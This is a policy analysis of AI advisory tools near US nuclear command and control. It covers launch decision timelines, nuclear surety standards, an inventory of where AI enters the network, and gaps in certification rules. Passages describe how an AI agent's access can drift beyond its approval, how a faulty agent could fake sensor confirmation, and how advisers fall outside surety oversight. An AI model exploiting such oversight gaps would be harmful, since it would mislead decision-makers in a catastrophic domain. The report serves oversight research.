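# AI advisers near nuclear command and control: deciding whether they need nuclear-grade assurance

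## How nuclear decisions are made and what nuclear surety means

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of sensors, facilities, people and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on a nuclear response and send orders to its forces. The American network has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some of the software in and around the network is advisory, meaning that it gives people information, assessments or options but cannot command a weapon. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, wants AI to do more of this advisory work. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that STRATCOM's commander told Congress in 2025 that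 AI was central to modernising the network.

Nuclear surety is the set of policies, procedures and controls that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Surety rules require formal certification before use and inspection afterwards. These rules don't fit AI advisers well, because an adviser can affect a nuclear decision without direct contact with a weapon.

### Sole authority

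Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this power, called sole authority, to Harry Truman's presidency and a 1948 policy paper that left the decision to the president. The Pentagon restated the rule in 2024. The president need not consult anyone and can go ahead even if every adviser objects. Military advisers must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of the nuclear forces. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) points out that even the defence secretary has no vote and does not confirm the order.

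Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Blair, a former missile launch officer, doubts that this duty would be much of a safeguard, because the Pentagon sends the launch order directly to the crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same time.

In India and Pakistan, collective bodies led by the prime minister make the decision. But where one person decides, as in the United States, the rest of the network informs that person and carries out the order.

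### From detection to launch

A nuclear decision can start with the military or with the president. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes these two cases as the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. Cold War planners built the American system for the first case, a surprise missile attack, and most published descriptions cover that case.

Much of the work behind a nuclear decision happens years earlier. The White House issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Pentagon staff and STRATCOM planners turn the guidance into targets and strike options, which lawyers review. The options go into the "black book", which a military aide keeps near the president at all times. STRATCOM updates the plans continually, for instance when Russia builds or dismantles missile silos.

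If another country launches a ballistic missile, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

Staff at NORAD and STRATCOM then judge what the data mean. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how STRATCOM divided this task into detection, discrimination and notification in a 2011 instruction, which newer procedures may have replaced. Detection means distinguishing a launch from background such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means telling the command centres. STRATCOM acknowledged in the instruction that operators can adjust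 the rate of mistaken reports but can never reduce it to zero. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, which NORAD's commander assesses, the standard is much closer to certainty.

The main technical safeguard against false warnings is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar in the same way at the same moment. Human analysts also weigh the warning against the international situation. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, staff caught every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential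 decision on nuclear use. But confirmation takes time because the radars can detect a missile only once it has flown into range. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive.

While the assessment goes on, officials hold an emergency conference over secure lines and bring in more senior people as the threat looks more real. If the president needs to join, the Pentagon command centre contacts the White House Military Office, which connects them. The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may add advice if they are reachable. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the STRATCOM commander.

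When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the senior duty officer at the Pentagon centre convenes a formal nuclear decision conference. The president can pick an option from the black book, ask for a different one, wait for more information or do nothing. STRATCOM can prepare a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but it could not build a strike with hundreds of weapons for new objectives in the time available during a crisis.

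To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock anything. The Pentagon centre converts the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check the message against codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, two officers in each crew then turn their keys together. Two of the five crews in a squadron are enough to launch its 50 missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

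### How many minutes each step allows

According to Blair, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive from the other side of the planet and 15 from a submarine close to the coast. If the president wants to launch before the attack lands, all the steps have to be completed in that time. Lewis gives the most pessimistic figure for how much of it the president would have in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

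| Step | Who acts | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellite | Satellite and ground-station operators | Almost immediate (Knight-Boyle) |
| Confirmation by radar | Radar operators, NORAD, STRATCOM | About 10 minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle) |
| Briefing on options | STRATCOM commander | As little as 30 seconds (Blair) |
| Decision | President | Under 10 minutes (Knight-Boyle); 6 or less (Blair); 2–3 at best (Lewis) |
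| Proof of identity | President, Pentagon command centre | A few seconds (Blair) |
| Sending the order | Pentagon command centre | 1 minute (Knight-Boyle); a couple of minutes (Blair) |
| Launch after the order | Missile and submarine crews | From 2 minutes for land-based missiles; about 15 for submarines (Knight-Boyle) |

Estimates of how long a president would have to decide differ partly because they start counting at different points. Knight-Boyle counts from the moment someone notifies the president. Lewis starts with the 30-minute flight time and subtracts the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to launch the land-based missiles from their silos. Blair's six minutes apply to some high-threat situations. No president has had to make this decision with missiles on the way, so the estimates are based on exercises, interviews and arithmetic.

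Chambers and colleagues describe three phases of a nuclear decision: assessing the situation, developing courses of action, and directing the force. They object to the idea of a fixed sequence leading to launch. Officials can move back and forth between the first two phases many times, and a nuclear strike is a possible outcome, not the presumed one. In a regional war the process could take hours or days. Blair, by contrast, writes that exercises still "jam" the president, meaning that they press for quick authorisation of a strike while an attack appears to be under way. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the system in practice drove the president towards launching under attack.

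The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chambers and colleagues mostly describe what the procedures permit, while Blair describes what people rehearse. Chambers and colleagues also report that the military has made its conference scripts more conversational and has trained less exclusively for a massive attack. For anyone judging an advisory system, the slower case deserves at least as much attention as the few-minute one, because over two or three days staff can put hundreds of questions to the software and build their briefings from the answers. A president with two or three minutes can use only what is already on the screen or on the phone line.

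### What nuclear surety means

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes two aims of surety. A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and it must never detonate at any other time or for any other reason. These aims conflict because an extra lock makes an accident less likely but also gives a properly ordered weapon one more way to fail. Engineers therefore treat reliability (whether the weapon works as designed) and safety (what happens when something goes wrong) as separate problems.

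Safety standards limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. In a credible accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit before the enabling signals arrive is one in a million per accident. Designers meet these limits largely with physical devices. A "stronglink" is a switch that responds only to one particular pattern of electrical pulses. Each modern firing set has two independent stronglinks, and the pattern for one of them cannot be stored in the weapon, so a person must enter it. A "weaklink" is a part needed for detonation that fails under heat or shock before the other protections do, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. People are subject to similar controls, such as the two-person rule, which requires at least two screened and knowledgeable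 people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon.

Above the engineering stand four general standards. The Pentagon reissued them on 17 December 2024, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). They require positive measures, that is, design features, safeguards and procedures, to:

1. prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield after an accident or incident, or after a crew has jettisoned it;
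2. prevent deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing of weapons, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. prevent inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, in all normal environments and in credible abnormal ones;
4. prevent unauthorised access or actions, by physical or digital means, that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised pre-arming, arming, launching or release.

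Pre-arming means setting up a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that leads to detonation. An abnormal environment, such as a fire, is one in which nobody expects the weapon to stay fully reliable. The mention of digital means reflects the purpose of the update. Department of Defense officials explained in a press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960 and now had to account for digital threats. The older rules stay in force until the department publishes rules implementing the changes and the armed services revise their own.

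The department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an undesired event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. Surety therefore requires that failure be extremely unlikely, and that someone can show that it is. The mere possibility of failure is not enough to exclude AI software from nuclear work, since a stronglink might fail too.

All four standards concern what happens to a weapon. If a president who has been misled about events orders a launch through the proper channels and the crews carry it out, no standard has been breached, and the second expressly allows for the order.

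### Three kinds of advisory system

The American nuclear command and control network already uses software for many tasks. Saltini and colleagues list software that characterises threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, shows commanders their options and the likely consequences, and composes launch messages once a human has decided. The message software carries out a decision, so it is not an advisory system. The rest inform people, but "AI adviser" can mean very different things, and three kinds need to be distinguished.

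A sensor-data classifier sorts each reading into one of a few categories, such as launch or no launch, or warhead or decoy. Engineers can test it by counting its mistakes on recorded or simulated readings whose true category they know. This testing is weakest for rare events, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

A planning tool works out options from objectives, targets and available forces. Older tools calculate trajectories from fixed flight profiles. Saltini and colleagues expect AI versions to generate strike options and re-rank them continuously as new intelligence comes in. A reviewer can still check much of the output against known limits, such as whether a weapon has the range to reach its target, but will find it harder to check whether the tool left out a better option.

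A decision-support agent runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. When a user asks a question in ordinary words, the agent searches databases, runs other software, works through several steps and writes an assessment or a recommendation. If that software includes a classifier or a planning tool, the tool's errors pass into the agent's answer, perhaps without the warnings that came with them, and the agent can add its own. Because the agent can produce an unlimited range of answers, testers cannot check them all and count the wrong ones.

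A faulty stronglink, a safety device inside a nuclear weapon, could help set off the weapon, while a faulty assessment from a decision-support agent has an effect only if someone believes it. That person may be the officer who briefs the president, which raises the question of whether a system that only informs people needs the same assurance as one that can directly affect a weapon.

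## Finding the AI systems that bear on nuclear decisions

Assessors have to find an AI system before they can judge how much assurance it needs. A good way to search is to start with the people who take part in a nuclear decision and work outward through the software that informs them.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of NC3, taken from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and carrying out orders, and managing the forces. For each function, an assessor can write down who does the work, which screens, reports and calls they rely on, and which software produced or filtered the information. The assessor can then ask which software produced or filtered the data that this software takes in, and can reasonably stop where somebody checks the information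 against independent evidence before passing it on.

The search moves outward through rings, and the public evidence varies a lot from ring to ring. Below, "in use" means an official or specialist source describes AI already being used, and "wanted" means officials have said they plan to use AI or would like to. Uses with neither label are conjecture.

| Ring | What to look for | Public evidence of AI |
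|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors and data fusion | Software that detects launches, tracks missiles or combines sensor reports | In use, mostly simple forms |
| Decision support and adaptive targeting | Tools that summarise a situation or build strike options | Wanted, with some tools in development |
| Communications and cyber defence | Tools that route messages or look for intruders | Cyber defence under way; routing wanted |
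| Maintenance | Tools that predict equipment failures | In use according to specialists, who name no system |
| Tools outside NC3 | Intelligence and conventional planning software whose output reaches the same people | In use in war |

### The modernisation programme

The Pentagon is replacing much of the nuclear command-and-control network, so new software will enter it for years. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimates that current plans to modernise command, control, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion from 2025 to 2034. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at $154 billion when the cost of sustaining these systems is included.

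The budget request for fiscal year 2027 is newer but less informative. The Department of Defense, which has also been called the War Department since September 2025, asked for $71.4 billion for nuclear modernisation. Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the money covered NC3 as well as the nuclear forces. But the department's announcement itemises only $28.4 billion, all of it for a new bomber, two new missiles and a new submarine.

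Satellites and aircraft are the most visible purchases. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes a $13 billion programme for airborne command posts, the first of which should reach its base in Nebraska in the early 2030s. The move from analogue to digital equipment matters more for an inventory, because engineers can connect an AI tool to digital data without building new hardware. Hays expects the move to bring more speed but also new openings for cyberattack.

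Budget documents are a poor guide to where AI bears on nuclear decisions. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Gebara (2026), the Air Force general responsible for nuclear integration, told a House subcommittee that the Department of the Air Force manages about three-quarters of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. In the NC3 part of his statement, he discussed satellites, command aircraft and cybersecurity but did not mention AI. A year earlier, he had sat on a panel where a fellow general called AI a necessary part of the next NC3 network.

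### Warning sensors and data fusion

AI is already used in this ring, though mostly in old and simple forms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. Rule-based software is far easier to test than a language model because engineers write its conditions in advance and the same input always gives the same output.

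Data fusion means combining reports from many sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. It combines data that used to be in separate systems, so NORAD's operators can assess threats faster. An assessor should record which sensors feed a fused picture, because a single faulty program could distort reports that staff believe are independent.

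Officials want more automation here because they expect more data. The Pentagon's plans for fiscal year 2026 included $12.9 billion for missile warning and tracking from space, most of it from a separate spending law. At an Air & Space Forces Association symposium in March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said that processing data quickly was probably the most critical reason to use AI (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*).

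The claim that AI can warn of an attack before any launch is still conjecture. Mishra and Reiner write that predictive software can look for warning signs in weapons deployments and troop movements, but they don't identify a nuclear warning centre that relies on such software.

### Decision support and adaptive targeting

Adaptive targeting means building or changing strike options during a crisis. STRATCOM's leaders have been fairly open about wanting AI for this. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing AI tools to support human-led decisions. A month later he said that if a president asked for something new, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to speed up work on intelligence products and on the status of his forces.

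Cotton distinguished this planning work from the decision itself, and said that STRATCOM did not have and would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. The distinction is fair, but it does little to settle which systems belong in an inventory. Although a tool that drafts options for the president within minutes doesn't make the decision, it belongs near the top.

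These ambitions are fairly new. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI and referred only to new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. By 2025 Cotton was telling Congress that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In a 2024 speech published by STRATCOM, he said the command was exploring "all possible technologies" for modernising NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that he also called for research into the risks, including unexpected behaviour that AI might introduce into nuclear decision processes.

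Admiral Richard Correll, who now commands STRATCOM, warned in an August 2026 speech that AI, cyber operations and social media carry the effects of a war far beyond the battlefield (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). His warning was about how wars spread and doesn't amount to a plan for AI at his own headquarters.

*IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) recounts that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sent a team to STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in the summer of 2026 to discuss its early findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners. The institute says that STRATCOM and the War Department also have representatives on the executive committee of the project behind those findings. The command is therefore taking part in the research, but this is not evidence that it has adopted any particular tool.

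A decision-support agent inside NC3 therefore belongs under "wanted". Mishra and Reiner do write that expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a problem, have shortened decision times in nuclear command, but they give no example. They describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning built for one specific task.

### Communications, cyber defence and maintenance

In his most specific proposal, Neuman imagined AI choosing the fastest and most secure path for orders from the national leadership to the forces that would carry out a strike. He said that with signals travelling in many directions and some paths compromised, a human operator could not work out which path was safe.

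Such a tool is an adviser if it shows an operator a recommended path, though by Neuman's own account the operator could not tell whether the recommendation was right. If it sends the message itself, it is part of the system that carries the order, and an assessor should remove it from the list of advisers and treat it as something closer to the weapon. Neuman also wanted a person to check that the data were correct, since AI is only as good as its data. Checking a message's content does not verify the choice of path.

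AI use in cyber defence has gone further, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) cites it as an example of work that is still advancing. The tools look for signs of intrusion in network traffic and alert staff, who may distrust a data feed or switch to another. An assessor should find out whether the software can cut off a connection by itself, because a false alarm could then remove a real source of warning.

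Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same 2025 panel that AI could study past data to predict maintenance needs and reduce unexpected interruptions. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the uses that already exist. Such tools are usually remote from nuclear decisions, but they become more closely involved as soon as someone puts their forecasts on a commander's display. Cotton wanted AI to tell him the status of his forces, and a forecast that certain missiles or radio links will soon fail is part of that status.

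Some uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise can be given the lowest priority. The Federation of American Scientists' memo gives the example of modelling how warheads age, which happens largely within the Department of Energy and carries less operational risk. A badly secured model could still leak weapon designs, but that risk has little to do with advice in a crisis.

### Intelligence and conventional planning tools

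In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department had focused on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

This suggests that few advanced AI tools have entered the core of the nuclear network so far, but it is only partly reassuring, because the uses that come before the core in adopting them are those in the outermost ring. As Chambers and colleagues found, analysts weigh a missile warning against the international situation, and their view of that situation comes from ordinary intelligence. In a regional war that threatens to turn nuclear, the same senior officers may follow the conventional fighting and prepare the nuclear options.

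Maven is the clearest example. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video, and the software company Palantir has since built it into a system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours during the American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February. This evidence is firm enough to list Maven as "in use" for conventional war.

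Maven's role in particular strikes is disputed, including one that killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

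At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The uncertainty about Minab matters as much to an inventory as the strike itself, because if a model's maker can't tell what the model contributed to a strike, an assessor can't assume that anyone will be able to reconstruct its contribution to a nuclear briefing. The inventory should therefore note whether each tool keeps a record of its outputs and who received them.

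NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's military operations. The alliance also has a nuclear role, and Gebara told Congress that the United States had fully deployed a modern nuclear gravity bomb, the B61-12, in Europe in 2025. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the staff who advise on those weapons also work from Maven's picture of a conflict, so an assessor would want to find out.

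Missile defence overlaps with nuclear warning because the two share some radars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. If Golden Dome's software sorts radar tracks before NORAD's staff see them, it belongs in the warning ring, however it is labelled in the budget.

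Daniel Boguslaw's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic in June 2026, makes the more alarming argument that the AI behind the Iran strikes is on its way into the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" operations. These operations aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by methods including cyberattack, sabotage and air strikes. The argument is informed conjecture, because Boguslaw infers what is coming from contracting records, government documents and commanders' statements. It is also compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgement, because a tool that searches for mobile missile launchers would count as intelligence analysis in the Pentagon's accounts even if the launchers carry nuclear missiles.

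### China, Russia, Britain and France

Much less public information is available about other countries. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Gebara told Congress that China is shifting towards launching on warning, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. This depends on assessing sensor data quickly and accurately, so China has a reason to automate its warning system. That is weak evidence that it has done so, and this entry therefore stays under conjecture.

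Russia inherited a partly automated system called Perimeter from the Soviet Union. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet engineers designed it so that a small crew in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Perimeter helps to carry out a launch and isn't an adviser. The nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle that Gebara lists among Russia's new weapons isn't an adviser either. Both often come up in discussions of AI and nuclear war, but neither is evidence of what software informs Russia's leaders.

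Like the United States, Britain and France have promised human control over nuclear use, but the promise doesn't specify which advisory tools they use. The outer ring of systems that bear on nuclear decisions probably differs between the two countries. Britain assigns its nuclear forces to the defence of NATO, while France stays out of the alliance's nuclear planning group, so what NATO's staff learn from Maven can reach British nuclear planning more directly than French planning.

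### How an inventory fails

The number of systems in the American nuclear command and control network is uncertain. Gebara told Congress that there were over 150. The Pentagon budget text reproduced in HigherGov's *Nuclear Command, Control, & Communications* gives approximately 200 "systems, platforms, networks, and applications", the Federation of American Scientists' memo gives over 200 components, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250. These figures may all be right, since what one source counts as a single system another may count as several applications. But an AI tool is often a single application inside a larger system, so a complete list of 150 systems could still omit it.

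Classification and divided management make these systems harder to find. Cotton told Congress in 2025 that STRATCOM needed AI platforms "across multiple classifications", which means the tools will sit on separate networks with separate access rules. A reviewer with clearance for one network may see a summary arrive from another without learning that a language model wrote it. STRATCOM leads the NC3 enterprise, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities remain split among other organisations. One office would need the clearance and authority to trace information across all these networks and organisations.

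A search of nuclear contracts would also miss tools that the military bought for other purposes, such as Maven, and commercial software, which the Pentagon has sought to use in future NC3 improvements. Hays adds that NC3 modernisation must fit in with a wider Pentagon effort to link the sensors and forces of all the armed services, and every new link gives conventional software another route to nuclear staff. The search should therefore start with the people who receive the information and work back to its sources, rather than start from a list of nuclear programmes.

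An AI agent can take on new work whenever an administrator connects it to another database or program, whereas a conventional planning tool mostly does the same job until someone installs a new version. Suppose a headquarters approves an agent to summarise maintenance reports. Later, someone gives it access to force-status data so it can rank repairs by urgency, and then to intelligence reports so it can explain why a repair matters. Officers start asking it which forces would be ready in a crisis. Each step looks minor, but the agent has moved from the maintenance ring to decision support, and its approval still describes a tool for summarising maintenance reports.

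Mishra and Reiner expect AI to develop within four or five years into integrated platforms that combine many intelligence sources and generate courses of action in seconds, so this kind of drift will probably become more common. Besides an agent's name and purpose, its entry in the inventory should give the model version, every data source and tool it can reach, the people who receive its answers, and the official who can widen its access. A change to any of these should trigger a new review before the agent goes back into use.

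## Checking whether existing surety rules cover an advisory system

Once an assessor has an inventory, they check which entries already fall under nuclear surety rules. The public rules cover the weapon, whatever carries it, and the software connected to either. They usually cover an AI adviser only if its output feeds into weapon software, regardless of how good its advice is. Classified rules may be broader.

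### The Pentagon's surety instruction

The main public rule is Instruction 3150.02, which contains the four surety standards and applies to nuclear weapon systems. The Department of Defense defines such a system as a nuclear weapon, the means of delivering it, and the equipment, facilities, procedures and people that support them. This definition clearly covers a bomber, its bombs, its crew and its loading equipment. It is hard to apply to a STRATCOM screen that summarises a crisis, because the screen supports a decision about whether to use weapons at all and belongs to no particular weapon or aircraft.

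The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) describes support equipment as tools, test equipment and similar gear, along with the software that runs them. That description doesn't seem to fit the screen, though someone could try to include it as support equipment.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) seems broader, because it requires the armed services to certify support equipment and software "that affect nuclear surety". However, the department defines surety as measures against weapon incidents, unauthorised detonations and loss of weapon effectiveness on the way from storage to target. Bad advice to a president causes none of these. An adviser that reported broken missiles as working would come closer, although it would not have caused the faults.

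Under the same manual, combatant commanders, including the head of STRATCOM, must notify the groups that study weapon safety for each armed service of significant changes in how the commanders plan to operate. Deciding to rely on an AI agent to build strike options could count as such a change. The relevant group would then have to decide whether the weapon's safety rules needed a new study, and it could decide they didn't.

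### A valid order given on false advice

Suppose a decision-support agent tells STRATCOM's staff that two independent sensors have confirmed an attack, when it has counted one faulty data feed twice. The commander passes this on to the president, who orders a strike through the proper channels, and the missile crews carry it out.

None of the four surety standards has been breached:

- The standard on accidents doesn't apply, because no weapon was in one.
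- The standard on deliberate launches makes an exception for orders from competent authority, and no authority ranks above the president.
- The standard on inadvertent launches doesn't apply either. People may well call the war inadvertent, but the crews meant to turn their keys.
- The standard on unauthorised access and actions doesn't apply, because everyone who touched a weapon or sent a message had the authority to do so.

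The Department of Defense's definition of deliberate unauthorised use leads to the same result, because the president approved the use in this case. For weapon systems, the term means the loss of a weapon, or an intentional launch, release or detonation that proper command authority has not approved.

The case is a little less clear if an enemy planted the false data. The definition begins by covering any consequence of deliberate malevolent acts, which would include a launch that an enemy brought about by deception. But the examples that follow are a detonation without the president's authorisation, an explosion that could lead to one, and theft. The fourth standard's reference to digital means doesn't help much, because it covers digital attacks that may lead to the loss or *unauthorised* use of a weapon, and a launch ordered by a president whose information an enemy had corrupted would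 be authorised.

This gap probably follows from the purpose of surety, which is to ensure that weapons can be used when the president orders it and never otherwise. The coded locks on warheads delay unauthorised people while "facilitating authorized use", in the words of the Department of Defense's safety manual. A surety standard that let crews or engineers block a launch because they distrusted the president's information would give them a veto that even the defence secretary lacks. Assurance about the information therefore has to come earlier in the process. For missile warning, much of it comes from dual phenomenology, which the agent in this example defeated by making one source look like two.

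### What the classified directives might cover

In its instruction, the Department of Defense calls the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control "of paramount importance", but leaves the details to a classified directive, S-5210.81.

An outsider therefore can't tell whether the department treats the accuracy of the president's information as part of command-and-control safety, whether advisory software needs a certificate, or who would issue one. The edition the department cites dates from April 2017, and the presidential directive on the same subject dates from December 2015. Their drafters can't have had today's language-model agents in mind. General wording might still cover such agents, and officials may have issued newer guidance.

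The public documents suggest that the rules focus on physical protection and survival under attack. The instruction makes one senior official responsible for the physical security of critical command-and-control facilities, and another for reporting on tests of whether the systems would survive in combat. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014), which a later version has replaced, lists the rules that then governed the safety, security and custody of these systems. Their titles cover subjects such as electromagnetic pulse, sensitive information, physical security and technical performance. None mentions the quality of advice, though titles are weak evidence of what the rules contain.

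STRATCOM's instruction on missile warning is public only in a redacted copy, which the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Early Warning* (2026) summarises. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes another STRATCOM instruction, which treats nuclear command and control as measurable by testers and gives the reliability of its procedures as a probability. That probability is about what crews will do, and crews become involved only after the president has decided.

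An assessor with the right clearance should read S-5210.81 first. An assessor without that clearance should record the coverage of command-and-control advisers as "unknown" rather than "not covered", which would be a guess.

### Which software the Air Force manual covers

The most detailed public rules on nuclear software are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022), also called Manual 91-119. The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, pre-arm, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to authorise or monitor its use, or to make it safe. It also covers some software for buildings that hold weapons, some test software, and software that exchanges data with any of these.

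The list applies only as clarified by the manual's chapter on critical signals, which narrows it considerably. Without that chapter, the words "target" and "monitor" would cover many advisers, since a tool that drafts strike options handles targeting data and a display of missile status monitors weapons.

A critical signal is an action or message that helps to make a weapon safe or to activate one of its critical functions, which are the functions that ready it for use. Examples are entering the code that unlocks a warhead, giving consent to pre-arm, firing a missile's motors and releasing a bomb from an aircraft. Each of these signals starts with human intent, which the Air Force defines as an authorised person's action to engage the critical function. The signal then travels through switches, processors and data lines until it acts on the weapon. A command to make the weapon safe need not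 start with human intent, because the system may send it automatically after a fault.

The office in charge of a weapon system must trace every critical signal from the human action to the weapon and list all the components in between. Anything that shaped the person's decision comes before this path begins, so an AI adviser would not appear in the analysis.

A Department of the Air Force manual describes two ways weapon software can harm nuclear safety. It can bypass human intent by creating or passing on an unauthorised signal, or it can fail to carry out human intent by not sending a command that makes the weapon safe. An AI adviser can also change what a person intends, and the manual has no category for this.

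The safeguards around human intent have the same limit. Before the final launch or release signal, the software must receive two separate human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. It must also flag improper entries and let the operator withdraw consent with a single action. These measures guard against accidental or improper entries, but someone acting on false information will give both affirmations on purpose. Withdrawing consent helps only if that person discovers the error before launch or release.

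A component on the signal's path counts as able to affect the signal only if it is designed to interpret the signal's meaning, or if it could alter the signal so that the weapon activates wrongly or can't return to a safe state. The second condition doesn't apply if the receiver can verify the signal. In the manual's example, a component that converts a pre-arm signal from one digital format to another has no safety impact if encryption protects the signal and the component can't interpret it.

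This test could exclude even the AI tool that General Neuman imagined for routing orders to the nuclear forces. It is uncertain whether an encrypted launch order counts as a critical signal. Even if it does, the tool could neither understand the order nor usefully alter it. The tool could lose or delay the order, but the Air Force generally treats a signal that fails to arrive as a reliability problem, not a safety problem.

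An adviser that reads missile status from certified software is a harder case. The Department of the Air Force allows frequent updates to less critical software in a weapon system, without a new safety certificate each time, if that software receives data from the critical software but sends none back. Every release must still pass tests of the connection. An adviser that met this condition could therefore be updated often while the certified software stayed the same.

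In practice, the Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply. An assessor reading the manual can only predict that decision, so it is worth asking the branch for a decision in writing.

### The mission planning exemption

The closest precedent for an AI adviser is a note in the manual's rules on targeting data. The Department of the Air Force protects this data as a critical signal, but exempts aircraft mission planning software from Nuclear Safety Design Certification, the Safety Center's finding that a design meets nuclear safety criteria. The Department's stated reason is that the operator establishes human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. For safety purposes, the signal starts with that entry, even if the planning software worked out everything the operator enters.

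The same reasoning would exempt almost any adviser. If an agent recommends an option, an officer briefs the president on it, and the president gives the order, human intent begins with the order. There is a good practical argument for drawing the line there, because without some cut-off, surety rules would extend to weather forecasts, maps and telephone calls, and certification could never be completed.

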